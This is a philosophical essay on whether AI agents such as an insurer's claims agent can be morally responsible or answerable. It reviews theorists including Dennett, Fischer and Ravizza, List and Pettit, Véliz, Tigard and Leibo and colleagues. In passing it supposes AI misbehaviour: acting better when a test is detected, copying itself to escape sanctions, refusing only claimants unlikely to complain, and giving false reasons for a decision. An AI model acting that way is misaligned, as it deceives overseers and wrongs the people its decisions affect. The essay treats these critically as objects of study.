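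The method works on the insurer's agent. If we assume that the agent wants to follow the policy and believes that such stains take weeks to form, we can correctly predict that it will refuse the next claim with similar stains. Keshet objected that predictive success doesn't make the agent's states meaningful to the agent. But even if Dennett is right about beliefs, a thermostat is not answerable for anything, and he never suggested that it was. In a 1976 paper on personhood, he wrote that persons must also be able to use language, treat others as having beliefs and desires, and reflect on their own. He later argued that HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, was at least a candidate for blame. Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM built to play Garry Kasparov, was not, because it had no thoughts about anyone's state of mind, including its own.

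By that standard, the insurer's agent would need not only a belief about the stains but also the ability to recognise that the claimant thinks it has misread the photographs, and to treat its own belief as something that might be wrong. Dennett opposed companies encouraging people to see such abilities where there were none, and in 2023 he called for heavy penalties for passing off AI systems as people.

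### Accountability as being the source

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed three much less demanding criteria for being an agent. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings affect each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. An ordinary thermostat is only interactive. One with a timer is also autonomous, and one that learns when the household gets up and revises its schedule meets all three criteria. Floridi and Sanders called an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, so a learning thermostat that can harm an elderly resident by letting the flat freeze would qualify.

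Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that tornadoes also meet the criterion of autonomy, since they operate without human help. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a tornado doesn't revise its own rules. That reply rules out tornadoes but not thermostats, which nobody would ask to justify themselves.

Floridi and Sanders distinguished accountability from responsibility. They held that an agent is accountable for something good or evil simply "if the agent is the source" of it. To be responsible, it must also have the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing. Véliz replies that it makes no sense to identify a moral agent without also evaluating it as a responsible one. This dispute is partly about words. Accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense is close to causal responsibility, the kind a driver has for an accident during his first seizure. It is useful to know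 which program caused a harm, because someone may have to change it. Floridi and Sanders suggested modifying, disconnecting and deleting programs as sanctions, all of which belong to what Strawson called the objective attitude. A defender of the presupposition argument can accept their whole scheme and still conclude that no machine is responsible.

### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) does give an account of responsibility. Frankfurt's neurosurgeon example had persuaded them that a man can be responsible for a decision even if he could not have made a different one. They therefore looked at the process that actually produced the decision and asked what decision it would have produced if the reasons had been different.

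Fischer and Ravizza divided reasons-responsiveness into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Receptivity has to follow an intelligible pattern and include some moral reasons. If the insurer's agent accepts that a floor nine days old cannot have stains that took weeks to form, it should accept the same about a floor three days old. Fischer and Ravizza required much less reactivity. Suppose a man stays in the pub although he knows that his daughter is waiting for him outside the school, but he would leave if the pub were on fire. In their view, this shows that the process behind his decision can react to reasons, so he is to blame for staying while his daughter waits. Requiring more reactivity would be a mistake, because anyone who regularly ignored good reasons would then escape blame for doing so.

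*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) divides the capacity into three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. To have the capacity, he must notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his route because of it. He could have the first ability without the second, like a man who knows that a remark is hurtful but doesn't see this as a reason not to make it.

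All of this could be true of a machine. But Fischer and Ravizza added that the process must be the agent's own, which depends on its history. A person makes the process her own by coming to see herself as the source of her actions and as someone others may fairly resent or thank for them. She must base this view of herself on evidence, as children do when they learn what happens after they push someone. Two systems with the same organisation today could therefore differ in responsibility, so Fischer and Ravizza are only partly functionalists. The insurer's agent would need some grasp of what its decisions do to people, and would need to have based its view of itself on that understanding. It would not be enough for it to produce the sentence "I take responsibility for this decision" because its developers had rewarded such sentences.

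### Three conditions from the study of groups

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed their account for committees, companies and states. As Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, explains, they define an agent as a system that represents how things are, has motivational states that specify how things should be, and acts when the two don't match. One of their examples is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must meet three more conditions:

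1. It faces a normatively significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the options.
3. It has the control that it needs to choose between them.

The robot fails the first two conditions, since whether the cylinders stand up makes no moral difference, and the robot couldn't judge the matter even if it did. Dai allows that someone could argue that a language model meets all three. Each time it responds to a prompt, it could produce one text or another, and it may represent one of them as better. But she thinks that AI systems fail the third condition for many kinds of harm, because a system can represent an option as better without being able to bring it about.

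This is true of a chatbot that can only talk, but less clearly true of an agent that can send a payment. An insurer could give its agent that power in an afternoon, and it would be strange if a change of permissions were enough to make a machine morally responsible. The difficult part of control is whether the agent's judgment of the evidence produces the outcome. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's syntax monster also issues orders that take effect, but the reasons it writes down are unconnected to those orders.

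### Companies and the people in them

List (2021) compares AI systems with companies and tentatively defends the view that both could be responsible agents. If a company can be responsible without a brain or feelings, perhaps a machine can too. He thinks consciousness might one day justify giving an AI system a stronger moral status, but he regards that possibility as very hypothetical and doesn't treat consciousness as a requirement for responsibility.

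List and Pettit have a good argument that a company's judgments can differ from those of the people in it. Suppose three managers at the insurer review the refused claim. They agree that they should refuse it only if the damage came from a slow leak and the policy excludes slow leaks.

| Manager | Was it a slow leak? | Does the policy exclude slow leaks? | Should the insurer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
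| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, although each manager's own answers are consistent. If the insurer adopts the majority's answers to the first two questions and draws the conclusion that follows from them, it will refuse the claim even though two of the three managers would have paid it. The insurer still has a position and reasons for it, and the claimant can ask it to defend them.

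Pettit makes a related point using the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but no court convicted anyone of manslaughter. Pettit argues that people sometimes have to hold a company itself responsible, since otherwise a badly organised company can do great harm for which nobody is adequately to blame.

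The comparison with machines fails at an important point, because every answer in the table came from a person who looked at the photographs or read the policy. The insurer can take account of the claimant's carpenter's invoice because someone there can understand it. Semler, who is sympathetic to machines, notes that companies have conscious members, and that her opponents could say this is what makes companies moral agents. Employees can also argue with a decision or resign over it, and may be ashamed of what the company did. So the case of companies shows that an answerable agent need not be a single organism, but leaves open whether it can have no people in it.

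A functionalist might imagine the insurer replacing its managers with software one at a time. If the software gave the same answers for the same reasons, the table would never change, and it would be odd for the insurer to stop being answerable when the last manager left. But this assumes that software can have reasons for its answers. Someone who denies that will say the insurer became less able to answer with each replacement, until nobody was left who could. The comparison with companies cannot settle this disagreement.

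The functional reply does offer some practical guidance. According to Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, List would have regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral, or if someone has agreed in advance to take on the liability. Da Silva thinks the first condition is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that liability agreements could fill a responsibility gap only by relying on norms for groups that people already have independent reasons to accept. If the insurer signed such an agreement, the insurer would answer to the claimant, not the AI system.

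### What to look for in the insurer's agent

An investigator can look for List and Pettit's conditions and Fischer and Ravizza's two abilities. The table below assumes the claimant has sent in the invoice showing that her floor was only nine days old.

| Condition | Evidence that the agent meets it | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A normatively significant choice | It can either pay or refuse, and one of these would wrong her | A fixed rule refuses every claim that mentions stains, and the agent only writes the letter |
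| Capacity to judge the choice | It applies the point about new floors to another customer's new ceiling | It repeats the point to her but misses it in a claim with different wording |
| Control over the choice | Its assessment of the evidence determines whether the payment goes out | The verdict stays the same when engineers alter that assessment |
| Receptivity to reasons | It gives the invoice weight, and gives none to her postcode | It gives way when she merely insists |
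| Reactivity to reasons | It reopens at least some claims because of evidence like hers | It always concedes the point and always refuses |

Testing the second condition requires a new case, because an agent might have learned the right reply to the old one. Semler borrows such tests from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case.

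One conversation would prove little, since an agent that samples its words may reply differently next time. Suppose engineers run three versions of the claim a hundred times each. The agent refuses 90 times without the invoice, 12 times with it, and 88 times when the claimant sends no invoice but complains at length. These results would be good evidence of receptivity. If the agent refused only 15 times when she complained, it would be responding to pressure instead.

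Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that nobody can run experiments like this on a human being. A surveyor who has seen an invoice cannot go back to not having seen it. Researchers can also alter a model's internal states to find out which ones affect its conclusions, although the methods are still immature. Like a surveyor's employer, researchers face the difficulty that the subject may behave better when it detects a test.

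### Rawls's two moral powers

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar set a higher standard than the accounts above. They take it from the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share even if they disagreed about God, the soul or the nature of the mind. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls said that people are free and equal citizens because they have two moral powers. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation, and to be motivated by them rather than merely comply with them. The second is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good.

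Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Understanding and applying a principle are cognitive abilities. Acting from a principle sounds more like a matter of feeling, but they think Rawls distinguished it from mere compliance because he was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them. These citizens differ from committed ones in how they would behave if their side gained power. A machine could therefore act from a principle if it would keep to it in a wide enough range of circumstances. One could test this by putting the machine sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and seeing whether its idea of fairness changed.

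This makes acting from a principle too easy. A lorry with a speed limiter keeps to the limit even when the driver is late and no police are about, but neither the limiter nor the driver is acting from respect for the law. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a monitoring program that blocks forbidden actions could help supply the commitment. Such a program might make a machine reliable without giving it a reason for anything it does. They would do better to rely on their other suggestion, that researchers look inside a system to see whether the principle itself guides what it does.

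The second power faces the objection that nothing can be good or bad for a machine that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that an artist who lives for her work and doesn't care whether it makes her happy has a conception of the good that makes no reference to how she feels. They also say that insisting a good life must involve feeling means relying on a disputed theory of welfare, which Rawls's conception of the person has to avoid.

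That second reply is fair in an argument about citizenship. It is less useful here, because someone who asks whether a machine can really answer for a decision need not share Rawls's reasons for avoiding disputed theories, and may think this one is true. The example of the artist doesn't refute the theory either, since she would presumably feel something if her studio burned down.

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* raises a different objection, that robots cannot be autonomous in the way responsibility requires because they are products of engineering. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer a similar worry about training by pointing out that parents and schools also shape what a child will find worthwhile. Rawls did not conclude from this that people have no conception of the good of their own, presumably because they can revise what they were taught. If so, a machine's autonomy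 depends on whether it could come to reject a value its developers gave it, for a reason they did not supply. Being engineered would not rule that out, though its developers might try hard to prevent it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that the first of Rawls's two moral powers equips an agent to offer a justification, and the second makes it fit to receive one. An agent with only the first could therefore owe the claimant a justification while nobody owed it one. The relationship would be unequal but coherent. The dying surveyor, who had nothing left to gain or lose, was in a similar position.

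Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that no current AI system has the two powers. They doubt that a transformer alone will ever have them, and they don't think the memory and tools that engineers now add are enough. Language models can analyse moral questions well, but they are "deeply inconstant" in practice, and comparisons with human weakness don't excuse this. Models can also work for longer and longer on particular tasks, but it is fanciful at present to suppose that one could pursue a conception of the good over anything like a human life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect machines to acquire the two powers only if people deliberately design them to. So on their view step 7 of the presupposition argument is false, but the claimant is still right to think that nobody is answering her when the insurer's agent replies.

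### Whether an agent without feeling can understand harm

Véliz thinks no design could succeed without sentience. She imagines moral zombies, creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. A woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and it moves. Véliz doubts it has responded to the woman's reason, because it doesn't know what pain feels like. In Darwall's version of this scene, Arnold has to recognise Bella's authority to make the demand, and Véliz adds that he also has to understand why she cares.

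Véliz draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. When people consider hurting someone, they remember what pain is like and flinch. A machine that feels nothing could have values only as items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, that person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it is only following an instruction. Véliz thinks such a machine would also go wrong in practice, because it has to rely on signs of what matters. A machine told never to make anyone cry, for example, would refuse to vaccinate children.

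The vaccination example is a good objection to a machine with a short list of rules. But as Semler says about a similar argument, the problem lies in how people program machines, not in consciousness. A language model can explain why a nurse should vaccinate a crying child, and nobody had to write that exception for it.

Semler replies to the main objection by distinguishing two ways of having the concept of pain: knowing what pain feels like, and knowing that people in pain want it to stop, that it distracts and frightens them, and that causing it requires a good excuse. She thinks the second is enough to know one's obligations. People understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like. And a woman who has sometimes been sad still has to listen to people who have had depression to understand it.

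Véliz requires some experience of pleasure and pain, but not of the particular kind of harm in question. She allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. A stricter requirement would be wrong, because some people are born with a rare condition that stops them feeling physical pain. If a woman with this condition moves off a stranger's foot because he says it hurts, she has surely responded to his reason. She also meets Véliz's actual requirement, because she has been lonely, bored and disappointed.

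Whether some experience is necessary is much harder to test, since every being that people agree is a moral agent has had plenty of it. Véliz offers psychopaths as evidence. They can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but they lack guilt and sympathy, so she thinks they cannot appreciate morality. Semler answers that they may understand morality and not care about it, in which case they would still be moral agents, though bad ones. They also have other difficulties in governing their behaviour, which might explain the failure equally well. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, because nobody has ever met an agent that understood morality without feeling anything. She thinks her opponents now have to explain why feeling is necessary.

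Feeling may be indispensable for some answers and not for others. The insurer's agent needs no feelings to defend its claim that stains take weeks to form, or to see that an invoice refutes it. But suppose the claimant says that it was cruel to send the refusal on the morning of her husband's funeral, when the agent had the date on file. A machine could correctly explain why grieving people find such letters hard to bear. If it had never found anything hard to bear, one might doubt that it understood her complaint, even if it described the complaint accurately. Semler would say that this doubt needs an argument. That is a reasonable request, but the doubt is reasonable too, and functionalists have not removed it.

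Véliz also warns that blaming algorithms would give the public an empty target and let the people behind them escape responsibility. This is a strong argument against blaming software today, but it doesn't bear on whether a machine could be answerable, since the machine and the people behind it might both be answerable.

### Which entity would answer

Even if a future version of the insurer's agent had the right organisation and could understand the claimant's complaint, the claimant would still need to know what she was complaining to. When she says "you refused my claim", "you" might refer to the model's weights, a running instance of the model, the character that signed the letter, or the whole agent with its memory.

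The weights, the numbers set in training, are more like a disposition to judge in certain ways than like someone who has judged. They are the same in every conversation, so the claimant might think of them as the agent's lasting character, but they judge nothing when they are not running. A developer may also supply the same weights to a thousand companies. One company's system may refuse her claim on the same morning that another's helps her lawyer contest it, and the weights record neither event.

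A running instance at least takes part in the conversation, but its continuity comes mostly from the text. Each time the claimant writes, the program typically gives the model the conversation so far, and different computers may handle successive messages. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an instance that lasted a few minutes might be sentient but could hardly be a person, because people exercise the moral powers over a lifetime. They therefore consider only systems with memory, stable dispositions and continuing commitments.

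A persona is a character that training or instructions lead a model to present. The insurer may have told the model to sign its letters "Clare, Claims Team". Clare might survive a change of weights, since the insurer could give the same instructions to a different model. The same model might also play Clare's supervisor when the claimant appeals. If Clare is a character, she can no more answer for the refusal than Hamlet can answer for killing Polonius. If "Clare" names a post in the claims department, we still need to know who or what fills it.

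The agent with memory is the best candidate. It includes the model, the program that runs it, the records of past decisions and the power to change those decisions. It could find the refusal, examine the grounds for it, withdraw it and remember having done so. But suppose the insurer replaced the model last night and kept the records. The new model is like a clerk who has taken over a colleague's files. She can defend or reverse his decision and report the reasons he wrote down, but she cannot answer for having thought those reasons good, because she never did.

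Something need not last a lifetime to answer for what it says. The dying surveyor needed only enough time to look at the invoice and telephone the insurer. If an instance gives a reason and the claimant challenges it a minute later, the instance has lasted long enough to deal with the challenge, whatever else it may lack. Answering for yesterday's decision requires more, but perhaps not memory, since on Smith's view people can be answerable even when they have forgotten their reasons. A surveyor who hits his head and forgets his visit to the kitchen still has to stand by his report or withdraw it, because it expressed his judgment. For a machine, having the same weights and a record of the decision might provide a comparable connection to what it decided.

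Answering for a reason also means no longer using it once it has been withdrawn, which raises a problem for machines that it does not raise for people. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that artificial persons could split into identical copies, merge again, or return to an earlier saved state, and they ask how many votes such a being should have. The claimant would have difficulty before any question of votes arose. Suppose the agent accepts her invoice on Monday and withdraws its reason for refusing her claim. On Tuesday a disk fails, and the insurer restores Sunday's copy, which sends her the old reason again. Or suppose two copies are handling her case, and one withdraws the refusal while the other defends it.

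Both copies have the same weights and the same records up to the moment they separated, so neither has a better claim to be the agent that refused her. The insurer could adopt a rule that a withdrawal by one copy binds all the others, as one partner in a firm can bind the rest, and could apply it to restored copies too. But then the copies would count as one party to the dispute partly because the insurer and the claimant agreed to treat them as one, and nobody could have discovered that they were one party by examining how each copy was organised.

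## The reply that responsibility depends on relations and practices

An insurer and a claimant can agree that two copies of an agent count as one party to their dispute. Perhaps agreements and habits can also help settle whether something is answerable at all, as philosophers who defend a relational account think. They begin with how people hold one another responsible, and only then ask what goes on inside a person or a machine.

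Many who give this reply follow Strawson. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, explains that Strawson thought the usual approach had things backwards because it looked for some independent fact that would justify people in resenting or praising one another. Strawson held that reactive attitudes such as resentment are already part of what it is to hold someone responsible.

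Holding someone responsible could matter in three different ways, which are easy to confuse.

| Thesis | What holding something responsible does | Comparison | When the insurer's agent would be answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | It is what makes the thing responsible | A banknote is money because people accept it as payment | When people generally demand answers from it and blame it for bad ones |
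| Developmental | It helps to produce the abilities that responsibility requires | A child learns to give reasons partly because adults ask for them | When such demands have given it those abilities |
| Conferred status | It gives the thing certain duties because this is useful | A court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad | When a legislature or some other body gives it the duty to answer |

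Someone can accept one of these theses and reject the others. A boy whose parents taught him to give reasons can still give them if everyone stops asking. A legislature can create a legal status and later abolish it without changing what its holders know.

### Whether blame can make something responsible

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard asks how people can and cannot hold machines responsible. He places two views at the ends of a spectrum. One treats responsibility as a process in which "holding is conceptually prior to being responsible" (quoted in Champagne, *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*). The other treats it as an objective property that people discover. Tigard does not fully commit to either view, but he leans towards the first.

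The process view is plausible about what people owe one another. A guest who arrives forty minutes late for dinner owes his hosts an explanation in some countries but not in others, and the difference has nothing to do with his psychology. The view is less plausible about who is to blame. Champagne imagines that the Chinese authorities arrest a tourist for spying and ask him where a secret briefcase is. He truthfully says he doesn't know, but a spy would say the same. State television broadcasts the story, and more than a billion people blame him. Champagne argues that if their blame could make him responsible, it should also be able to make him know where the briefcase is.

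If someone asks why a court holds a woman responsible for a theft, the natural answer is that she *is* responsible for it. But if she is responsible only because people hold her responsible, that answer is circular, because it explains why people hold her responsible by the fact that they do.

In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard replied that few theorists accept either extreme. He also cited Champagne's remark that a person whom a jury has found guilty "is (and thus was) guilty" as support for locating responsibility in practices. This second reply is weak because Champagne was assuming that the jury had used a proper method. A wrongly convicted person is innocent even before an appeal court overturns the verdict.

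A relational account has a better answer. A footballer can be offside only because people invented a rule about it. But everyone at the match may wrongly think he was onside, because the rule makes the answer depend on where he was standing. The practice of blaming people also has rules. Under them, people should stop blaming the tourist once they learn that he is not a spy. Tollon calls an emotion "fitting" when there is a reason of the right kind to feel it towards its object. A relational account can say that someone is responsible if blame, or a demand for reasons, would be fitting by the standards of the practice. This isn't circular, because whether blame is fitting depends on what the person did and could understand.

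This answer makes the constitutive thesis much less useful for arguing that machines can be answerable. If the standards mention abilities, then treating chatbots as answerable does not make them so, however many people do it. Someone has to find out whether chatbots have those abilities. People could change the standards, as they have changed the offside rule. But if they decided to call something answerable that could neither understand a reason nor give one, they would only be using the word in a new sense, and the claimant would be no closer to getting an answer.

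Champagne goes too far when he treats responsibility as independent of all social practice, like the difference between gold and fool's gold. One of his own examples is a woman in Quebec who had worked as a nurse for twenty years when officials found no evidence that she had a nursing degree. Nobody had shown that she was incompetent, but people still cared that she was not a real nurse. But she lacked a qualification, which is something other people confer. Whether someone is a real nurse therefore depends partly on a social practice, even though her patients' belief that she is one does not make her one.

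Tigard's clarification also narrows his disagreement with Champagne. In it, he says that AI systems are too different in kind from human beings to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. He holds that moral responsibility belongs primarily to the natural moral community, though that community now contains artificial agents and can adapt its attitudes and practices to them. He had already admitted, in a note to his first article, that his ways of holding machines responsible differ from the robust kinds of responsibility that people ascribe to one another. A defender of the presupposition argument could accept nearly all of this and object only that Tigard uses the word "responsibility" for something less robust.

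One of these lesser forms is technological answerability, Tigard's term for a system's capacity to recognise that people want an answer and to respond. Tollon gives the example of Netflix suggesting a programme. A viewer could ask why, and the system would report whether the suggestion came from her viewing history or from a sponsorship deal. Tollon warns that a company could design such answers to satisfy people while concealing what is wrong with its system. Champagne adds that the parts of a robot that produce the explanations people trust need not be the parts that perform the task, because engineers may have optimised the two for different goals.

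### To whom an answer is due

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, reject the attempt to sort real speakers from apparent ones, a distinction they find on all sides of the debate. Critics say that ChatGPT only seems to understand, while the Google engineer Blake Lemoine treated its rival LaMDA's claims of sentience as signs of something real. Both assume that people must discover what lies behind the words before deciding how to treat the system. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel trace this assumption to Plato, whose prisoners in a cave mistake shadows for real things, and find it again in Searle's Chinese Room.

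They propose looking instead at how a text comes about and what people do with it. A user, a developer, a company and a program all help produce a chatbot's reply, and none of them fully controls the result. The proposal draws on Roland Barthes, who held that the unity of a text lies with its reader rather than its author, and on a comparison of language to a dictionary, which defines each word with other words. On this view, a chatbot's text can have a meaning even if it has no speaker.

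This helps explain how the claimant can understand the letter refusing her claim, but not who has to defend the letter. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also cite Michel Foucault's history of authorship, in which texts came to have authors in the modern era because people wanted to hold someone responsible for them. They conclude that the author may now be disappearing. One could equally conclude that the claimant needs an author more than most readers do, because her claim for a kitchen floor was refused in an anonymous letter.

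She also needs to distinguish appearance from reality. If the letter says that stains led to the refusal when her postcode did, it gives only an apparent reason. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel deny that their view means "anything goes", saying that people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. That is a reasonable view of how much evidence an insurer should require, but setting standards together can't change which piece of information led to last week's refusal.

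Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say that responsibility is always responsibility to others, human and non-human, and they ask people to develop and use systems like ChatGPT accordingly. They do not claim that ChatGPT is itself a responsible agent. Coeckelbergh wrote in 2019 that technologies cannot be responsible moral agents, so humans have to be made responsible (quoted in Waltermann 2021, *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*).

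In 2020 Coeckelbergh added that answerability involves an addressee as well as an agent. People usually ask who is responsible and whether that person knew enough and had enough control. But someone else may be entitled to an answer, and Coeckelbergh thought this entitlement was an important justification for making AI explainable. Whether an explanation is adequate therefore depends on who receives it. A diagram of the network's internal states might satisfy an engineer, but the claimant needs a reason that she can compare with her carpenter's invoice and contest.

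Someone can be owed an answer even if she cannot ask for it herself. If the claimant had dementia, she would still be due one, though her son might have to obtain it for her. This fits Smith's view that people can be answerable even when nobody is present to demand their reasons. It also means that a machine could understand its reasons and still fail to answer, if it gave the right reasons to its developer but sent the claimant a standard letter. But a machine need not do the answering, since the insurer can owe the claimant the reasons and send an employee to give them.

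### Learning to answer by being asked

The clearest support for the developmental thesis comes from childhood. Tollon says that adults punish small children because it helps them develop, not because the children deserve it. The parents who ask the three-year-old why he pushed his sister have a similar aim. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people must come to see themselves as fair targets of resentment and thanks, which also seems to require that someone has resented and thanked them.

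Tigard mentions that AI might develop morally from the "bottom up" in a similar way. A child remembers his mother's anger and minds it. When the claimant complains about the letter that arrived on the morning of the funeral, the insurer's agent may apologise, but it may do the same thing to someone else the next day. For the agent to learn anything lasting, someone would have to store the complaint where the agent will use it, or train the model on it.

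Training might then make the agent apologise more gracefully, or it might lead the agent to check the file for deaths before sending a letter. Even the second change could be mere conditioning, but so is a toddler's first "sorry", which he says to get a biscuit. We begin to think he means it when he applies the lesson to a new situation without an adult's help, such as when he doesn't show off his new bicycle to a friend who has just lost hers. Similarly, it would be some evidence of development if the agent postponed a letter to a man whose daughter was in intensive care, without having been given any instruction about illness.

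So demands for reasons can help to develop an ability only in something that already has the beginnings of it. A parent who rebukes a child usually wants the child to become someone who can argue back. When a claimant rebukes the agent, however, the insurer or its supplier decides what the agent learns, and they may be content if it learns to make people stop complaining. A developmental argument for responsible machines therefore depends on who trains the machine and for what purpose, as well as on the machine itself.

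### Personhood in pieces

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, defend the third thesis, that responsibility is a status people confer because it is useful. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they describe personhood as a bundle of obligations, including those the entity owes society (its responsibilities) and those society owes the entity (its rights). They count anything with such a bundle as a person, whether or not it understands reasons.

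The idea of a bundle comes from research on property by Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom. Owning land involves several rights that can be held separately, so a farmer may have the right to use a field but not to sell it. Leibo and colleagues think people can divide personhood in the same way, for example by making an AI agent liable to sanctions without giving it a vote, or by letting it make contracts without assuming it is conscious.

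Two existing legal persons show how different the bundles can be. A ship's status mainly gives other people a way to recover what it owes. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship that has caused damage and have it sold to pay the claim if its owners do not appear. Lawyers invented this because ships can do great harm while their owners are far away or hidden behind other companies. The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle by local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor. Its status mainly gives people duties to care for it.

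Leibo and colleagues are most concerned about AI agents that have no owner. An agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner's death. If it then caused a loss, there would be nobody to sue. A law could require every agent to have a human or corporate owner, or a guardian with a duty to look after its affairs. They think this would not be enough, because owners and guardians die, disappear or hide. They propose making the agent itself "addressable" by giving it a registered name or a cryptographic identity, so that others can find it and hold it to its obligations.

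They ask which obligations it would be useful to give such an agent, and refuse to ask whether it is really a person. They discard any distinction that makes no practical difference. But whether an obligation is useful often depends on what the agent can do. A court can seize an agent's money even if the agent understands nothing, just as it can seize a ship. A duty to give reasons, however, is useful only if the agent can give the reasons on which it acted.

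Slavery is a more serious difficulty for the view that personhood is always a collective decision. Leibo and colleagues note that legal systems treated escaped slaves as quasi-persons to hold them responsible for what they did. On their view, a society that gave enslaved people a terrible bundle of duties and hardly any rights was not mistaken about what those people were. Yet enslaved people could understand reasons and answer for their conduct whatever the courts decided, which was part of why their treatment was so outrageous. Leibo and colleagues can condemn slavery, and they say that describing people as mere means makes it horrifically easy to justify hurting them, but they cannot say that the law was wrong about who was a person. If the law could be wrong about human beings, it could also be wrong about machines, by including or excluding them.

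### What sanctions on an AI agent could achieve

The status would be of little use if nobody could enforce it. Leibo and colleagues suggest cutting a badly behaved agent off from communication networks, making it pay for its computing, or giving it a bank account that closes when the money runs out. A court might seize its funds or have its software "arrested". They also borrow the *peculium* from Roman law. This was a fund that a slave owner gave a slave to trade with, and the law limited the owner's liability to that fund. An AI agent might have to hold a similar fund, or insurance, before it could do business.

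Suppose the insurer's agent has a fund of £50,000. An ombudsman finds that the agent wrongly refused the claimant £6,000 and orders payment from the fund. The claimant can then replace her floor, but whether the order achieves anything else depends on the purpose of the sanction.

| Purpose | What it requires | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The agent, or whoever controls it, expects the penalty and acts to avoid it | The agent learns to refuse only people who are unlikely to complain |
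| Satisfying a desire for justice | The injured people accept the penalty as a response to the wrong | The claimant feels that nothing has happened to anyone |
| Removal of a faulty agent | Someone can stop it from operating | A copy carries on under another name |
| Reform | The penalty leads to better decisions | The agent changes its wording and keeps its verdicts |

The four purposes come from Leibo and colleagues, and none of them requires the agent to understand that it wronged the claimant. An agent could lose money, change its behaviour and give excellent service afterwards without seeing anything wrong with its earlier decision. A company could use the penalties to retrain the model, and the "reform" would then be hard to distinguish from a repair.

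On deterrence, Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI systems with property would have something to lose, so others could deter them as they deter people and companies. Champagne replies that robots have nothing at stake. He follows Sparrow in holding that punishment requires a target that can suffer, and he expects trials of robots to look even more absurd than medieval trials of inanimate objects. Both sides may be right, because a program that acts to preserve its balance will respond to fines even if losing the money is not bad for it. The fine is then an incentive, but whether it is also a punishment remains open. Tigard notes that people fine corporations too, although it is implausible that a corporation could respond in the right way. He also thinks sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has become more intelligent than humans.

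Copying causes problems even in much less intelligent systems. A person who wants to escape a bad reputation has to move away, leave her friends and explain the gap in her employment history. An agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, as the directors of a failed company start another one without its debts. Leibo and colleagues conclude that institutions would have to create artificial versions of the obstacles that biology and society impose on people.

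They describe two ways of doing this. An individualist system would give each agent a permanent, non-transferable identity, with money at stake. If the claims agent wronged enough people, a registrar would cancel its registration and other agents would refuse to deal with it, much as medieval courts declared people outlaws. A relational system would identify an agent by its position, for instance as the claims agent under a particular supervisor in a particular company. After a wrong decision, the supervisor might lose some of its powers, and later agents from the same source would face closer checks. Copying itself would help an agent less, because a newcomer would need others to accept it and share the risk.

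Both systems rely on the companies that supply the underlying models to check credentials and refuse service to outlaws. Leibo and colleagues assume that these companies are few, identifiable and already under control. That assumption is doubtful where developers have published a model's weights, since anyone with enough computing power can run it without asking permission.

### Tollon's case for the objective attitude

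People could apply all of these sanctions with the same attitude they take to repairing a boiler. Tollon starts from Strawson, as many relational accounts do, but argues that this attitude is the right one. In his view, AI systems, like small children, are *exempt* from responsibility because of the kind of agent they are. He argues for this separately for each of Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility.

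The attitudes relevant to attributability are admiration and disdain for someone's character. When a considerate man shouts at his partner after a dreadful week at work, his outburst does not reveal his character. Tollon holds that current AI systems care about nothing, so they have no character. Any values they appear to hold come from the people who designed and deployed them.

Answerability concerns how well someone judged. A doctor who follows a diagnostic program's advice can regret her decision and resolve to decide differently next time. According to Tollon, the program can do neither, because it can supply only a technical explanation of its output. People outside the system have to decide whether the output was justified.

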